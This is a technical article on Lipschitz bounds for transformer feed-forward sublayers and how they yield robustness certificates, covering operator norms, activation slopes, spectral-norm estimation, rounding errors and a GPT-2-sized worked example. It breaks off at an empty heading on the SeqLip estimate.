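# Lipschitz Bounds on Transformer Feed-Forward Layers and Their Use in Certifying Language Models

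## Feed-forward sublayers, Lipschitz constants and robustness certificates

A Lipschitz bound on a neural network guarantees that when the input moves some distance, the output moves at most a fixed multiple of that distance. Machine learning researchers use these bounds mainly for certification, which means proving that no small change to an input can alter a network's answer. Testing cannot prove this, because trained networks that withstand random noise often fail under a much smaller, deliberately chosen change. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, are hard to certify this way because some of their parts have no finite Lipschitz bound. The feed-forward sublayer in its original form has a finite bound, which can be computed from just two matrices.

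### From tokens to scores

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a vector for each, called the token's embedding. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation and gave each token a vector of 512 numbers. Large models use vectors many times longer. The embedding is the initial value of the token's residual stream, a vector to which every later component adds its output (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

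A transformer layer adds to the stream twice, first from its attention sublayer and then from its feed-forward sublayer. For each token, the attention sublayer forms a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens in view, with weights that also depend on the tokens, and so carries information between positions. The feed-forward sublayer transforms each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts a token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities for the next token. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors to a standard size. Vaswani and colleagues placed one after each addition, whereas *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (2023) describes the other common layout, with normalisation before each sublayer and again before the output matrix.

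Written as a formula, the feed-forward sublayer is

$$f(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,\varphi(W_{\text{in}}\,x).$$

The up-projection $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the token's vector $x$ into a wider hidden layer. An activation function $\varphi$ then acts on each hidden entry separately; Vaswani and colleagues used ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The down-projection $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. In Vaswani and colleagues' model, the hidden layer had 2,048 entries and the model width was 512, so each matrix held about a million numbers. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) still gives this ratio of four as the typical choice. The original sublayer also adds a constant bias vector after each matrix, but the biases don't appear in the bounds because they cancel when one output of a matrix is subtracted from another.

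### Lipschitz constants and Jacobians

A function $f$ has Lipschitz bound $L$ if

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le L\,\|x-y\| \quad\text{for all inputs } x \text{ and } y,$$

where the bars stand for Euclidean length. The Lipschitz constant is the smallest $L$ for which this holds. A Lipschitz bound is any proven upper limit on that constant, however loose. The function $3x$ has constant 3. The function $x^2$ has none, because its slope grows without end, but between −1 and 1 its slope never exceeds 2 in size, so 2 is a local Lipschitz bound for that region.

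An upper limit on the Lipschitz constant is much harder to establish than a lower limit, because it has to hold for every pair of inputs. One pair is enough for a lower limit. For example, if two inputs lie 0.1 apart and their outputs lie 5 apart, the constant is at least 50.

The Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function can be expressed in terms of single inputs rather than pairs. The Jacobian $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs at $x$. A tiny step $v$ from $x$ changes the output by approximately $J(x)v$, so the sensitivity at $x$ is the operator norm $\|J(x)\|$, the greatest factor by which $J(x)$ can lengthen a vector. The Lipschitz constant equals the largest value of this norm over all inputs.

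To see that the constant is no larger than this maximum, call the maximum $M$ and walk in a straight line from $x$ to $y$. The total movement of the output is

$$f(y)-f(x)=\int_0^1 J\big(x+t(y-x)\big)\,(y-x)\,dt,$$

and since no step of the walk stretches by more than $M$, the total is at most $M\|y-x\|$. To see that it is no smaller, pick any point $x$ and the unit direction $v$ that $J(x)$ lengthens most. As $t$ shrinks to zero, the ratio $\|f(x+tv)-f(x)\|/t$ approaches $\|J(x)\|$, so no smaller $L$ can satisfy the definition.

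The straight path between two inputs has to stay inside the region under study, so *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) states the equality between the Lipschitz constant and the largest Jacobian norm for convex regions. It gives the version for functions with a single output, where the gradient replaces the Jacobian. ReLU networks have kinks where no Jacobian exists, but they are piecewise linear, so the largest norm among the linear pieces can be used instead.

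That maximum is hard to find. It is impossible to check every point of a 512-dimensional space, and sampling many points gives only a lower bound. The gradient at the test input is not a substitute, because a network can be flat at that input and steep nearby. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, warn that such measurements give a false sense of security.

One piece of structure does help. The feed-forward sublayer applies the same two matrices at every position, so a bound for one token carries over to a whole text. Take two sequences with token vectors $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Adding up the squared movements gives

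$$\sum_i \|f(x_i)-f(y_i)\|^2 \le L^2 \sum_i \|x_i-y_i\|^2,$$

which is the same bound $L$ for the sequence as a whole, whether it has ten tokens or ten thousand. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove this for any function that acts on separate blocks of its input. Attention mixes positions, so the argument fails for it, and in its standard form attention has no finite bound over all inputs.

### The margin certificate

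A classifier $F$ gives every class a score and predicts the class with the highest. A language model that outputs its most probable next token is a classifier in this sense, with one class per vocabulary entry. Softmax never changes the order of the scores, so the argument can use the scores that go into it. Let $c$ be the predicted class at $x$. The margin is its lead over the best competitor:

$$m(x)=F_c(x)-\max_{j\neq c}F_j(x).$$

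Now suppose that $F$ has Lipschitz bound $L$ and that someone adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the input. The vector of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The lead of $c$ over a rival $j$ is the inner product of the score vector with a vector that has 1 in place $c$, −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lead changes by at most $\sqrt2\,L\|\delta\|$. In the worst case the leader's score falls by $L\|\delta\|/\sqrt2$ while one rival's score rises by the same amount, which uses up the entire permitted movement. No rival can catch up as long as

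$$\|\delta\| < \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius, meaning that no smaller change to the input can alter the prediction. The inequality is strict because a tie could occur at the radius itself. Luo and colleagues generalize the bound to any $p$-norm by replacing $\sqrt2$ with $2^{1-1/p}$. This factor ranges from 1 for the 1-norm (the sum of absolute changes) to 2 for the $\infty$-norm (the largest change in any single entry). $L$ must be defined for the same norm.

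Tsuzuku and colleagues also prove a tighter bound for networks that end in a matrix, as language models do. Let $w_i$ be the row of that matrix for class $i$, and let $L_{\text{sub}}$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of everything before it. A perturbation $\delta$ then shrinks the lead of class $c$ over class $j$ by at most $L_{\text{sub}}\|w_c-w_j\|\|\delta\|$. This bound is small when the two classes have similar rows, since the gap between their scores can then barely change.

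Producing the certificate takes very little computation. $L$ depends only on the network, so one computation of it covers every input, and a single forward pass gives the margin.

### Loose bounds and false ones

If a network's true Lipschitz constant is 10 and its margin is 4, the certified radius is $4/(1.414\times 10)$, or about 0.28. A crude method that can only prove a bound of 1,000 gives the same network a radius of 0.0028. Both certificates are correct, since a loose bound only shrinks the radius. But if the perturbations of concern have a length of about 0.1, the first certificate guarantees that none of them will change the prediction, while the second doesn't cover any of them.

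Underestimating $L$ is worse than overestimating it, because it inflates every certified radius. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in bounds, that the usual iterative method for finding a matrix's norm approaches the answer from below, so stopping it early understates $L$. They also report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the reference code of one published certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, while attacks found adversarial examples within that distance at an even higher rate.

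Being robust is therefore different from being certified robust. A network is robust at an input if no perturbation up to a given size changes its prediction, whether or not anyone can prove it. Brau and colleagues give two examples of the difference. A network trained on heavily altered data may be hard to fool but offer no way to prove it. A linear classifier is trivial to certify because there is an exact formula for the distance to its decision boundary, but if its margins are small, the certificates only confirm that it is fragile.

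A large margin alone does not guarantee robustness. The tutorial compares two classifiers on one small colour photograph. The first, an ordinary 56-layer network, had a margin of 10.2, which vanished within a distance of about 0.07. A margin can fall no faster than $\sqrt2\,L$ per unit of distance, where $L$ is the network's Lipschitz constant, so $L$ must be at least about 100 for this network. The second classifier had a constant of at most 1 by construction. Its certified radius was about 0.24, more than three times the distance within which the first network's margin vanished, although this radius corresponds to a margin of only roughly 0.34.

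A certificate also does not show that the answer is correct. If a model is confidently wrong, the proof shows that it stays wrong throughout the neighbourhood. An extreme case is a model that ignores its input and always predicts the same class. Its Lipschitz constant is zero and no perturbation can change its prediction, but it is right only as often as that class occurs.

Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and whose predictions are proven stable within a stated radius. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 inputs correctly, and 60 of the 100 are certified at that radius, but 5 of those 60 are misclassified. Its certified accuracy is 55%. The true share of correct and stable predictions may be higher, because a prediction can be stable without a certificate.

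### From layer norms to usable radii

The link between Lipschitz constants and deceptive inputs goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change that would make an image classifier err, and found one that was hard to see for every sample they tried. They called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise strong enough to make handwritten digits hardly readable still left half of them correctly classified, while targeted changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

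To explain this, they treated the network as a chain of layers. If the first layer stretches distances by at most $L_1$ and the second by at most $L_2$, the two together stretch them by at most $L_1L_2$. Multiplying the bounds for all the layers gives the product bound for the whole network. ReLU never increases a distance, so the norm of a layer's matrix is enough to bound that layer. For AlexNet, the leading image classifier of the time, the eight layer bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000. With that value of $L$, even a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only about 0.000009.

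Szegedy and colleagues noted that a small Lipschitz bound guarantees that no adversarial examples exist, but a large one does not show that they do. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training but did not develop a guarantee for individual predictions.

Tsuzuku and colleagues supplied that step five years later by dividing the margin by the bound. They also derived tighter layer bounds for the components of image networks and an efficient way to compute them. On a small convolutional image classifier with ordinary training, the median certified radius was 0.012, enough to cover a change of one brightness step in several pixels. The median distance at which an attack succeeded was 0.97, about 80 times as far. They estimated that the product bound exceeded the network's true Lipschitz constant by a factor of about 40. Using a single constant for all inputs added only a further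 factor of 1.13, and the remaining factor of 1.82 lay between the local constant and the attack. The true constants are themselves estimates, based on the steepest gradients the researchers could find, but a factor of 40 is large enough that the product bound almost certainly accounts for most of the gap.

To remedy this, they added $\sqrt2\,cL$ to the score of every wrong class during training, so that the correct class had to outscore the others by enough to certify a radius of $c$. The same architecture then reached a median certified radius of 1.02, slightly more than the distance at which attacks had typically fooled the ordinarily trained version, and the factor of 40 fell to 1.42. The results were weaker for a larger, 16-layer network on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy fell from 98.31% to 96.38%, and its median certified radius was only a little above 0.029.

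All of these are image networks. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that they knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional models.

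## The two-matrix bound: operator norms and the slope of the activation

Szegedy and colleagues bounded an image network by multiplying one factor per layer. For the feed-forward sublayer, the same method needs three factors, one for each matrix and one for the activation function between them:

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\| \le s\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|\,\|x-y\|.$$

Here $\|W\|$ is the operator norm of a matrix $W$, and $s$ is the steepest slope of the activation, the largest absolute value of its derivative. This two-matrix bound depends only on the weights, so it can be computed without running the model on any text. It covers the original, ungated sublayer. Gated sublayers multiply two projections of the input together and have no such bound over all inputs.

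### Following two inputs through the sublayer

Take two inputs $x$ and $y$, and let $a=W_{\text{in}}x$ and $b=W_{\text{in}}y$ be the hidden vectors before the activation. Their difference is $W_{\text{in}}(x-y)$, so by the definition of the operator norm

$$\|a-b\| \le \|W_{\text{in}}\|\,\|x-y\|.$$

The activation then acts on each hidden entry separately. If its slope never exceeds $s$ in size, then $|\varphi(a_k)-\varphi(b_k)|\le s\,|a_k-b_k|$ for every entry $k$. Squaring and adding gives

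$$\|\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\|^2 \le s^2\sum_k |a_k-b_k|^2 = s^2\,\|a-b\|^2.$$

The down-projection lengthens this difference by at most $\|W_{\text{out}}\|$. Chaining the three inequalities gives the bound.

The Jacobian gives the same result more compactly. At any point it equals $W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,W_{\text{in}}$, where $D(x)$ is a diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes at the hidden entries. $D(x)$ lengthens a vector by a factor of at most its largest entry, which is at most $s$. The product of the three norms usually overstates the true constant, because the direction that $W_{\text{in}}$ lengthens most is rarely both scaled by the full slope and mapped to the direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ lengthens most.

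*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) gives the bound in this form for GELU transformers, with $s=1.129$.

### How steep the activation is

ReLU has slope 0 for negative numbers and 1 for positive ones, so $s=1$. GELU and SiLU, two smooth alternatives, have slightly larger maximum slopes. Both lie below the line $y=x$ for positive $x$ and approach it as $x$ grows. To close that gap, they must rise faster than the line somewhere, so their maximum slopes exceed 1.

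GELU multiplies its input by $\Phi(x)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Let $p(x)=e^{-x^2/2}/\sqrt{2\pi}$ be the bell curve, which is the derivative of $\Phi$ and itself has derivative $-x\,p(x)$. The product rule gives

$$\text{GELU}'(x)=\Phi(x)+x\,p(x),\qquad \text{GELU}''(x)=p(x)\,(2-x^2).$$

The second derivative is positive between $-\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt2$ and negative outside, so the slope peaks at $x=\sqrt2$. Its value there is

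$$\Phi(\sqrt2)+\sqrt2\,p(\sqrt2)\approx 0.92135+0.20755=1.1289.$$

The slopes at $x$ and $-x$ add up to 1, so the lowest slope is about −0.129, and the peak is also the largest slope in absolute value. Luo and colleagues give this proof, along with one for SiLU, which multiplies its input by the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$. The slope of SiLU peaks at about $x=2.399$, where $x\tanh(x/2)=2$ and the slope is $\tfrac12+\tfrac{x}{4}\approx1.0998$.

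Published constants don't always agree with these. *CertViT* (2023), a method for certifying pre-trained image transformers, takes 1.12 for GELU from a graph of the derivative. *LipsFormer* (2023), a transformer design with Lipschitz components, gives 1.0998 because it uses the approximation $x\cdot\text{sigmoid}(1.702x)$. This approximation is SiLU shrunk by a factor of 1.702 both horizontally and vertically, which leaves its maximum slope unchanged. The constant is correct for the approximation but about 2.6% too low for exact GELU, so a bound built on it is unproven for exact GELU. Luo and colleagues correct an earlier paper that gave the sigmoid's constant as 1 instead of ¼, a harmless error because an overestimate keeps the bound valid.

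Squared ReLU, which squares positive inputs and sets negative ones to zero, has no finite $s$ because its slope at a positive $x$ is $2x$, which grows without limit. If another constraint keeps the hidden entries below some value $B$, then $2B$ bounds the slope locally.

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) replaced squared ReLU in a small language model for this reason, using GELU divided by 1.1289, whose steepest slope is exactly 1. The two-matrix bound is then the product of the two matrix norms. Their printed formula divides that product by 1.1289 again, which makes it about 11% too small. The extra division would be correct in a bound on the size of the output, because $|\text{GELU}(x)|\le|x|$ and so the rescaled function shrinks every hidden entry by a factor of at least 1.1289. It is wrong in a bound on the distance between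 two outputs, because the rescaled function has slope 1 at $x=\sqrt2$ and so doesn't shrink small differences there.

### Three norms for the same matrix

The derivation also works for the maximum norm (the largest absolute entry) and the $\ell_1$ norm (the sum of absolute entries). In both, as in the Euclidean norm, an activation that stretches no single entry by more than a factor of $s$ stretches the whole vector by at most $s$. Only the operator norms of the matrices change.

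For Euclidean length, the operator norm is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value. For the maximum norm, it is the largest absolute row sum. Suppose that no entry of $v$ exceeds 1 in absolute value. Entry $i$ of $Wv$ is $\sum_j W_{ij}v_j$, which is at most $\sum_j|W_{ij}|$, and choosing each $v_j$ as $+1$ or $-1$ to match the sign of $W_{ij}$ attains this bound. For the $\ell_1$ norm, the operator norm is the largest absolute column sum. Multiplying $W$ by a vector with a single entry of 1 and zeros elsewhere gives one column of $W$. Spreading the same total over several entries gives a weighted average of columns, up to sign changes, and its $\ell_1$ norm cannot exceed the largest absolute column sum.

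The matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

has row sums 3 and 2 and column sums 1 and 4, so its norm is 3 for the maximum norm and 4 for the $\ell_1$ norm. Its spectral norm is about 2.92.

A bound in one norm must be converted before it applies to distances in another. The Euclidean length of a vector with $d$ entries lies between its largest absolute entry and $\sqrt d$ times that value. A Euclidean bound $L$ therefore implies a bound of $\sqrt d\,L$ in the maximum norm, and at realistic sizes this can be tighter than the bound computed directly in the maximum norm.

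The input and output can also be measured in different norms, as long as both matrices use the same norm at the hidden layer. For example, the input can be measured by Euclidean length and the output by its largest entry in absolute value. The down-projection then contributes its row norm, the largest Euclidean length of any row, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits each output entry to the length of the corresponding row times the length of the hidden vector. The row norm is never larger than the spectral norm, so this bound on the change in any single output entry is at least as tight.

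### RMS-to-RMS norm

Euclidean length grows with the number of entries even if the entries themselves stay the same size. A vector of 768 ones has length 27.7, and a vector of 3,072 ones has length 55.4. Researchers who want to compare layers of different widths often use the root mean square instead, $\|x\|_{\text{RMS}}=\|x\|/\sqrt d$, which is 1 for both vectors. *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (2026) gives the corresponding operator norm for a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs:

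$$\|W\|_{\text{RMS}\to\text{RMS}}=\|W\|_2\,\sqrt{\frac{d_{\text{in}}}{d_{\text{out}}}},$$

where $\|W\|_2$ is the spectral norm.

Interest in this norm comes from training. Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023), in *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*, argue that a network's internal representations change usefully at every width if the spectral norms of its weight matrices, and of their updates, scale like $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$. Each matrix then has a roughly constant RMS-to-RMS norm. An RMS-to-RMS norm of 1 corresponds to a spectral norm of 2 for an up-projection from 768 to 3,072 entries, and ½ for the down-projection.

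Over the whole sublayer the conversion factors cancel. Let $d$ be the model width and $h$ the hidden width. The RMS-to-RMS norm of the up-projection is $\sqrt{d/h}$ times its spectral norm, that of the down-projection is $\sqrt{h/d}$ times its spectral norm, and the product of the two is

$$\sqrt{\frac hd}\,\|W_{\text{out}}\|_2\cdot\sqrt{\frac dh}\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2=\|W_{\text{out}}\|_2\,\|W_{\text{in}}\|_2.$$

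The two-matrix bound is therefore the same number in Euclidean and in RMS units, because the sublayer's input and output have the same width. A matrix that converts 768 entries into scores for a vocabulary of 50,257 has no second matrix to cancel its factor, so an RMS-to-RMS norm of 1 there means a spectral norm of about 8.1. Anyone who takes a whole-model bound from a paper that uses RMS units has to convert it before dividing a margin by it.

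### One token or a whole text

Because the sublayer treats each token separately, the two-matrix bound $L$ carries over unchanged to the Euclidean distance between whole texts. The other common choice is to measure a change to a text by the largest change to any of its tokens. The bound carries over here too:

$$\max_i\|f(x_i)-f(y_i)\| \le \max_i L\,\|x_i-y_i\| = L\max_i\|x_i-y_i\|.$$

Newhouse and colleagues use the largest-change distance, with the RMS norm for each token. The constant is the same under both distances, but the size of a perturbation can differ. If 100 tokens each move by 0.1, the sequence moves by 1 in Euclidean distance and by 0.1 in the largest-change distance.

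The constant stays the same only because each token has its own input. When a network stacks the outputs of several functions that read the same input, the bound grows. Luo and colleagues prove a Euclidean bound of $\sqrt{L_1^2+L_2^2}$ for two such functions with constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. *LipsFormer* uses the looser sum $L_1+L_2$ for the parallel heads of an attention sublayer.

### Computing the spectral norm

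Row and column sums take one pass over a matrix. The spectral norm has no comparable formula, and most implementations approximate it by power iteration:

1. Choose a random vector $v$ of length 1.
2. Compute $Wv$. Its length is the current estimate of the norm.
3. Multiply $Wv$ by the transpose $W^\top$, rescale the result to length 1, and use it as the new $v$.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

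Each round multiplies the part of $v$ that lies along the $i$-th singular direction by the square of the $i$-th singular value. The part along the direction with the largest singular value therefore grows relative to the others, and $v$ turns towards that direction. For the small matrix above, starting from $(1,0)$, the successive estimates are 1, 2.8636 and 2.9206, and the true value is 2.9208.

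Apart from rounding, power iteration never overestimates the norm, because the norm is the maximum of $\|Wv\|$ over all vectors of length 1 and each estimate is $\|Wv\|$ for just one of them. This is why Brau and colleagues warn against stopping early. If the estimates for both matrices are 1% too low, the two-matrix bound is about 2% too low and a certified radius computed from it is about 2% too large. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) makes the same objection to power iteration for convolutional layers.

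Researchers often run the iteration for a long time. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) used at most 10 rounds per update during training, then ran the iteration to a tolerance of 0.00001 before computing the certified accuracies it reports. The remaining error is probably negligible, but a small change between rounds doesn't prove that the estimate is close to the true value, because an unlucky starting vector can make progress very slow.

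One remedy is to add a small margin to the estimate and check that the result is an upper bound. If the estimate is 2.9206, one can propose $c = 2.93$. Then $c$ exceeds the spectral norm of $W$ exactly when $c^2I-W^\top W$ is positive definite, which a Cholesky factorisation can test.

Another method, Gram iteration, approaches the norm from above. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it can't be smaller than the largest singular value. Each step replaces the matrix $M$ with $M^\top M$, which squares every singular value and makes the largest dominate. After $n$ steps, the $2^n$-th root of the Frobenius norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound on the original spectral norm. For the small matrix, the bound is 3 before the first step, 2.9230 after one step, and 2.920813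 after two, while the true value is 2.920810.

The upper bound can also exceed the spectral norm by only a limited factor. A matrix with $r$ nonzero singular values has a Frobenius norm at most $\sqrt r$ times its spectral norm, so after $n$ steps the bound is too large by a factor of at most $r^{1/2^{n+1}}$. For $r=768$ and ten steps, this is about 1.003. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) reports convergence to numerical zero error in fewer than 12 steps, where power iteration needed up to 5,000. Each Gram step takes more computation because it multiplies whole matrices instead of a matrix and a vector.

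### Rounding errors

Even Gram iteration can fall below the true norm if the computer rounds down intermediate results. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a certifier that truncates its numbers to 16 decimal places after each step and adds a proven bound on the resulting error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that certifier's exact fractions too slow for large matrices. He instead ran Gram iteration in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, tracked the rounding error, and proved that the result never falls below the true norm.

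Murray also shows that rounding within the network can invalidate a certificate. A network in floating-point arithmetic has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can shift the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. On three ordinary image classifiers in 32-bit arithmetic, he found pairs of inputs that contradict a certificate only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are far too small to matter. In 16-bit arithmetic, the radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009.

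He then altered a classifier of handwritten digits by adding a bias of one million to every entry of its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect at the output. The two-matrix bound does not depend on biases, so the certificates hardly changed, and accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. But the huge intermediate values produced large rounding errors, and 24 of the 9,549 certified test images had a nearby image that the network classified differently. The equivalent attack on a classifier of small colour photographs invalidated 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

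Murray's search found no false certificates for naturally trained models at ordinary radii, so it is reasonable to assume the real-number bound holds when nobody has tampered with the weights. His correction doesn't yet extend to GELU or SiLU, because it requires an activation that the computer can evaluate without rounding, such as ReLU.

### An example at the size of GPT-2

OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) is a convenient test case because its feed-forward sublayer is ungated and uses GELU. The smallest version has a model width of 768 and a hidden width of 3,072. Suppose that the entries of both matrices are independent Gaussians with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02, as in GPT-2's basic initialization.

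Random matrix theory gives the spectral norm of such a matrix to good accuracy. If it has $m$ rows, $n$ columns and standard deviation $\tau$, the largest singular value is close to $\tau(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$. Here that is

$$0.02\,(\sqrt{768}+\sqrt{3072}) = 0.02\,(27.71+55.43)\approx 1.66,$$

for both matrices, since they have the same two dimensions in opposite order. The two-matrix bound is then $1.1289\times1.66\times1.66$, or about 3.1. If a token's vector moves by 0.1 at the entrance to the sublayer, the sublayer's output moves by at most 0.31.

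The row and column sums are much larger. The average absolute value of an entry is about 0.016, so the absolute values in a row of 768 entries add up to about 12.3, and the largest of the 3,072 row sums in the up-projection is roughly 13.4. Each row of the down-projection has 3,072 entries, and the largest row sum is roughly 51. The largest column sum is roughly 51 in the up-projection and 13.4 in the down-projection.

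| Measure of distance | Norm of $W_{\text{in}}$ | Norm of $W_{\text{out}}$ | Bound with GELU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 1.66 | 1.66 | 3.1 |
| RMS | 0.83 | 3.33 | 3.1 |
| Maximum norm | 13.4 | 51 | about 770 |
| $\ell_1$ norm | 51 | 13.4 | about 770 |

The bound of 770 is mostly an artefact of the method. Converting the Euclidean bound to the maximum norm multiplies it by $\sqrt{768}$ and gives about 86, which is also a valid bound on the same quantity and about a ninth of the size. The row sums are large because each one covers the case where a hidden vector's signs match that row exactly. With random weights, no small change to the input can produce such a match for every row of both matrices at once.

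The actual GPT-2 starts with a smaller bound than 3.1 because it also scales the matrices that write to the residual stream, including the down-projection, by $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of additions to the stream. With twelve layers and two additions per layer, $N$ is 24, so the norm of the down-projection falls to about 0.34 and the two-matrix bound to about 0.64.

These figures don't describe the model after training, because the formula for random matrices assumes independent entries and training changes entries in a coordinated way. Even a small coordinated change can change the spectral norm substantially. For example, adding 0.002 to every entry of the up-projection, a tenth of the standard deviation, barely alters the typical size of the entries. But the added matrix alone has a spectral norm of $0.002\times\sqrt{768\times3072}$, or about 3.07, and the norm of the sum rises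 from 1.66 to more than 3. A trained model's norms therefore have to be computed from its trained matrices.

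## Tighter bounds for a single sublayer

The two-matrix bound can be far too large even when both norms are exact, because the direction that $W_{\text{in}}$ stretches most rarely passes through the activation into the direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ stretches most. A sublayer with two inputs, two hidden units and ReLU gives a simple example:

$$W_{\text{in}}=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_{\text{out}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

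Both matrices have spectral norm 3, so the two-matrix bound is 9. But $W_{\text{in}}$ triples only the first entry and $W_{\text{out}}$ triples only the second. The sublayer triples each entry once and applies ReLU, so its Lipschitz constant is 3.

### Alignment in wide layers

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, trace part of the looseness of product bounds to this misalignment. Let $u$ be the hidden direction in which the most-stretched output of $W_{\text{in}}$ lands, and $v$ the hidden direction that $W_{\text{out}}$ stretches most, both of length 1. The activation multiplies each entry of $u$ by a slope $\sigma_k$, which lies between 0 and 1 for ReLU. If the other singular values of both matrices are negligible, the fraction of the product bound that survives is

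$$\Big|\sum_k \sigma_k u_k v_k\Big|.$$

The largest possible value comes from switching off every unit for which $u_kv_k$ has the wrong sign. For random $u$ and $v$ in a very wide layer, they prove that this value is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32. Misalignment at one activation can therefore make the product bound about three times too large.

Tighter bounds help less for matrices at GPT-2's basic initialization, because many of their singular values are close to the largest. The product of the two matrices' norms is 2.76, while the norm of the single matrix $W_{\text{out}}W_{\text{in}}$ is about 1.35 according to random matrix theory. If every GELU unit had its peak slope of 1.129, the sublayer would stretch some direction by $1.129\times1.35$, or about 1.5. A method that lets each slope vary freely must include this case, so it can improve the earlier bound of 3.1 by at most a factor of about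 two. Training changes the singular values, so the gap on trained transformers has to be measured.

### On/off patterns of ReLU units

At any input away from a kink, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the diagonal matrix $D$ in the Jacobian $W_{\text{out}}DW_{\text{in}}$ is a pattern of ones and zeros. The largest norm over all patterns,

$$\max_{D}\ \|W_{\text{out}}\,D\,W_{\text{in}}\|,\qquad D_{kk}\in\{0,1\},$$

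is a Lipschitz bound and never exceeds the two-matrix bound. In the diagonal example the four patterns have norms 0, 3, 3 and 3, so the maximum equals the true constant.

In other networks the pattern maximum can exceed the true constant, because some patterns never occur. For example, the network $f(x)=\text{ReLU}(x)-\text{ReLU}(-x)$, with one input and two hidden units, equals $x$ and so has constant 1. The pattern with both units on has norm 2, but no input makes $x$ and $-x$ positive together. Adding a bias of 1 to each hidden unit turns both on between −1 and 1, which raises the constant to 2. The true constant therefore depends on the biases, which do not appear in the two-matrix bound. Suitable biases can produce any pattern at $x=0$, so the pattern maximum is the largest constant that any choice of biases could give.

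A layer with $h$ hidden units has $2^h$ patterns. Twenty units give about a million patterns, which a computer can check one by one. With the 3,072 units in a layer of the smallest GPT-2, the number of patterns would have 925 digits, too many to check this way.

### What the hardness theorem covers

Scaman and Virmaux prove that it is NP-hard to decide, given two matrices $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ and a number $\ell$, whether the Lipschitz constant of $W_{\text{out}}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{in}}x)$ is at most $\ell$. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can decide this correctly for every pair of matrices in time polynomial in their size.

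The proof starts from the known NP-hard problem of maximising $\sum_i (h_i^\top\sigma)^2$ over vectors $\sigma$ with entries between 0 and 1. The vectors $h_i$ become the columns of $W_{\text{in}}$, and $W_{\text{out}}$ has one row of ones and zeros elsewhere. If $\sigma$ is the diagonal of $D$, the only nonzero row of $W_{\text{out}}DW_{\text{in}}$ has entries $h_i^\top\sigma$, and its squared length is the sum to be maximised. The vectors $h_i$ are linearly independent, so every activation pattern occurs at some input. An algorithm that computes the exact Lipschitz constant would therefore also solve the original problem.

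The theorem covers the exact Euclidean Lipschitz constant over all inputs, for worst-case matrices and ReLU without biases. It still applies to matrices with the shape of a transformer sublayer, because hidden units with zero weights can pad the construction to any width. But it does not show that the constant is hard to compute for a particular trained model, and it does not address GELU or how close an efficient upper bound can come to the exact constant. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2024) cites the theorem as showing that numerical estimation is NP-hard, which is broader than what the theorem proves.

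Local Lipschitz constants are easier to compute over small regions. If an input lies on no kink, the ReLU pattern is fixed close enough to it, so the local constant there is the norm of one matrix. *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias* (2026) notes that polynomial-time algorithms can compute local constants to any accuracy when the radius is small enough.

### The SeqLip estimate

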